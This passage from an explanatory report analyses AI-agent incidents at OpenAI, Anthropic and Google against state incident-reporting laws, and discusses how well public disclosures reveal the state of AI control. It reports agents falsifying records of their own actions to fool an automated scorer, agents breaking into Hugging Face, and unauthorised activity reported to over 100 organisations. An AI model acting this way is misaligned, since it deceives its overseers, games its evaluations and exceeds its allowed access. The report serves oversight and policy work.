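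The Hugging Face incident is a closer case. Some agents falsified records of their own actions, and the exemption for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because this test measured hacking skill. But in the cases the investigators saw, agents that wrote about falsifying records were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that the agents were not deceiving the company or that the deception did not increase catastrophic risk enough to count. If the incident counted, California's reporting deadline was 4 August, and the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will apply from 2027 would have ended on 23 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, within both limits, although a public announcement is not a report to the state.

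Anthropic's incidents probably fell outside the law as well, since the company's account describes a model that misjudged where it was, not one that deceived its developer. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic published the incidents within nine days, so it would have met California's deadline anyway. Too little is public about Google's incident to judge whether the law covered it, but the same narrow definition would apply.

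A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives the company no reason to look for incidents. A law could fix this by requiring developers to search their records regularly, though searching is expensive. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

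### What the known cases leave out

The public knows about these incidents because a victim, a journalist or the developer revealed them, so they are not a fair sample of what AI agents have done. By 26 September, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The public has details of only a few of these cases. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the Hugging Face incident is the most severe OpenAI has identified so far. It may therefore not be typical.

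The cases also can't show which company has the best control. OpenAI has reported the most incidents, but it has also described the largest search, and a company that never checks its records will have no incidents to report. Anthropic's search gives something closer to a rate, about one incident in 35,000 test records, but the company missed one of the four incidents at first and may have missed others. The rate also applies only to tests, many of them with safeguards switched off, and not to the products customers use.

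Public disclosures may make control look worse than it is, because companies have little reason to announce each time a safeguard stops an agent. They may also make agents' behavior look easier to explain than it is. Investigators could study the Hugging Face attack in detail because the victim noticed it, OpenAI had kept the records and the agents wrote out their reasoning. Investigators would have no case to study if an agent broke in unnoticed and wrote nothing down, and newer models write down less of their reasoning.
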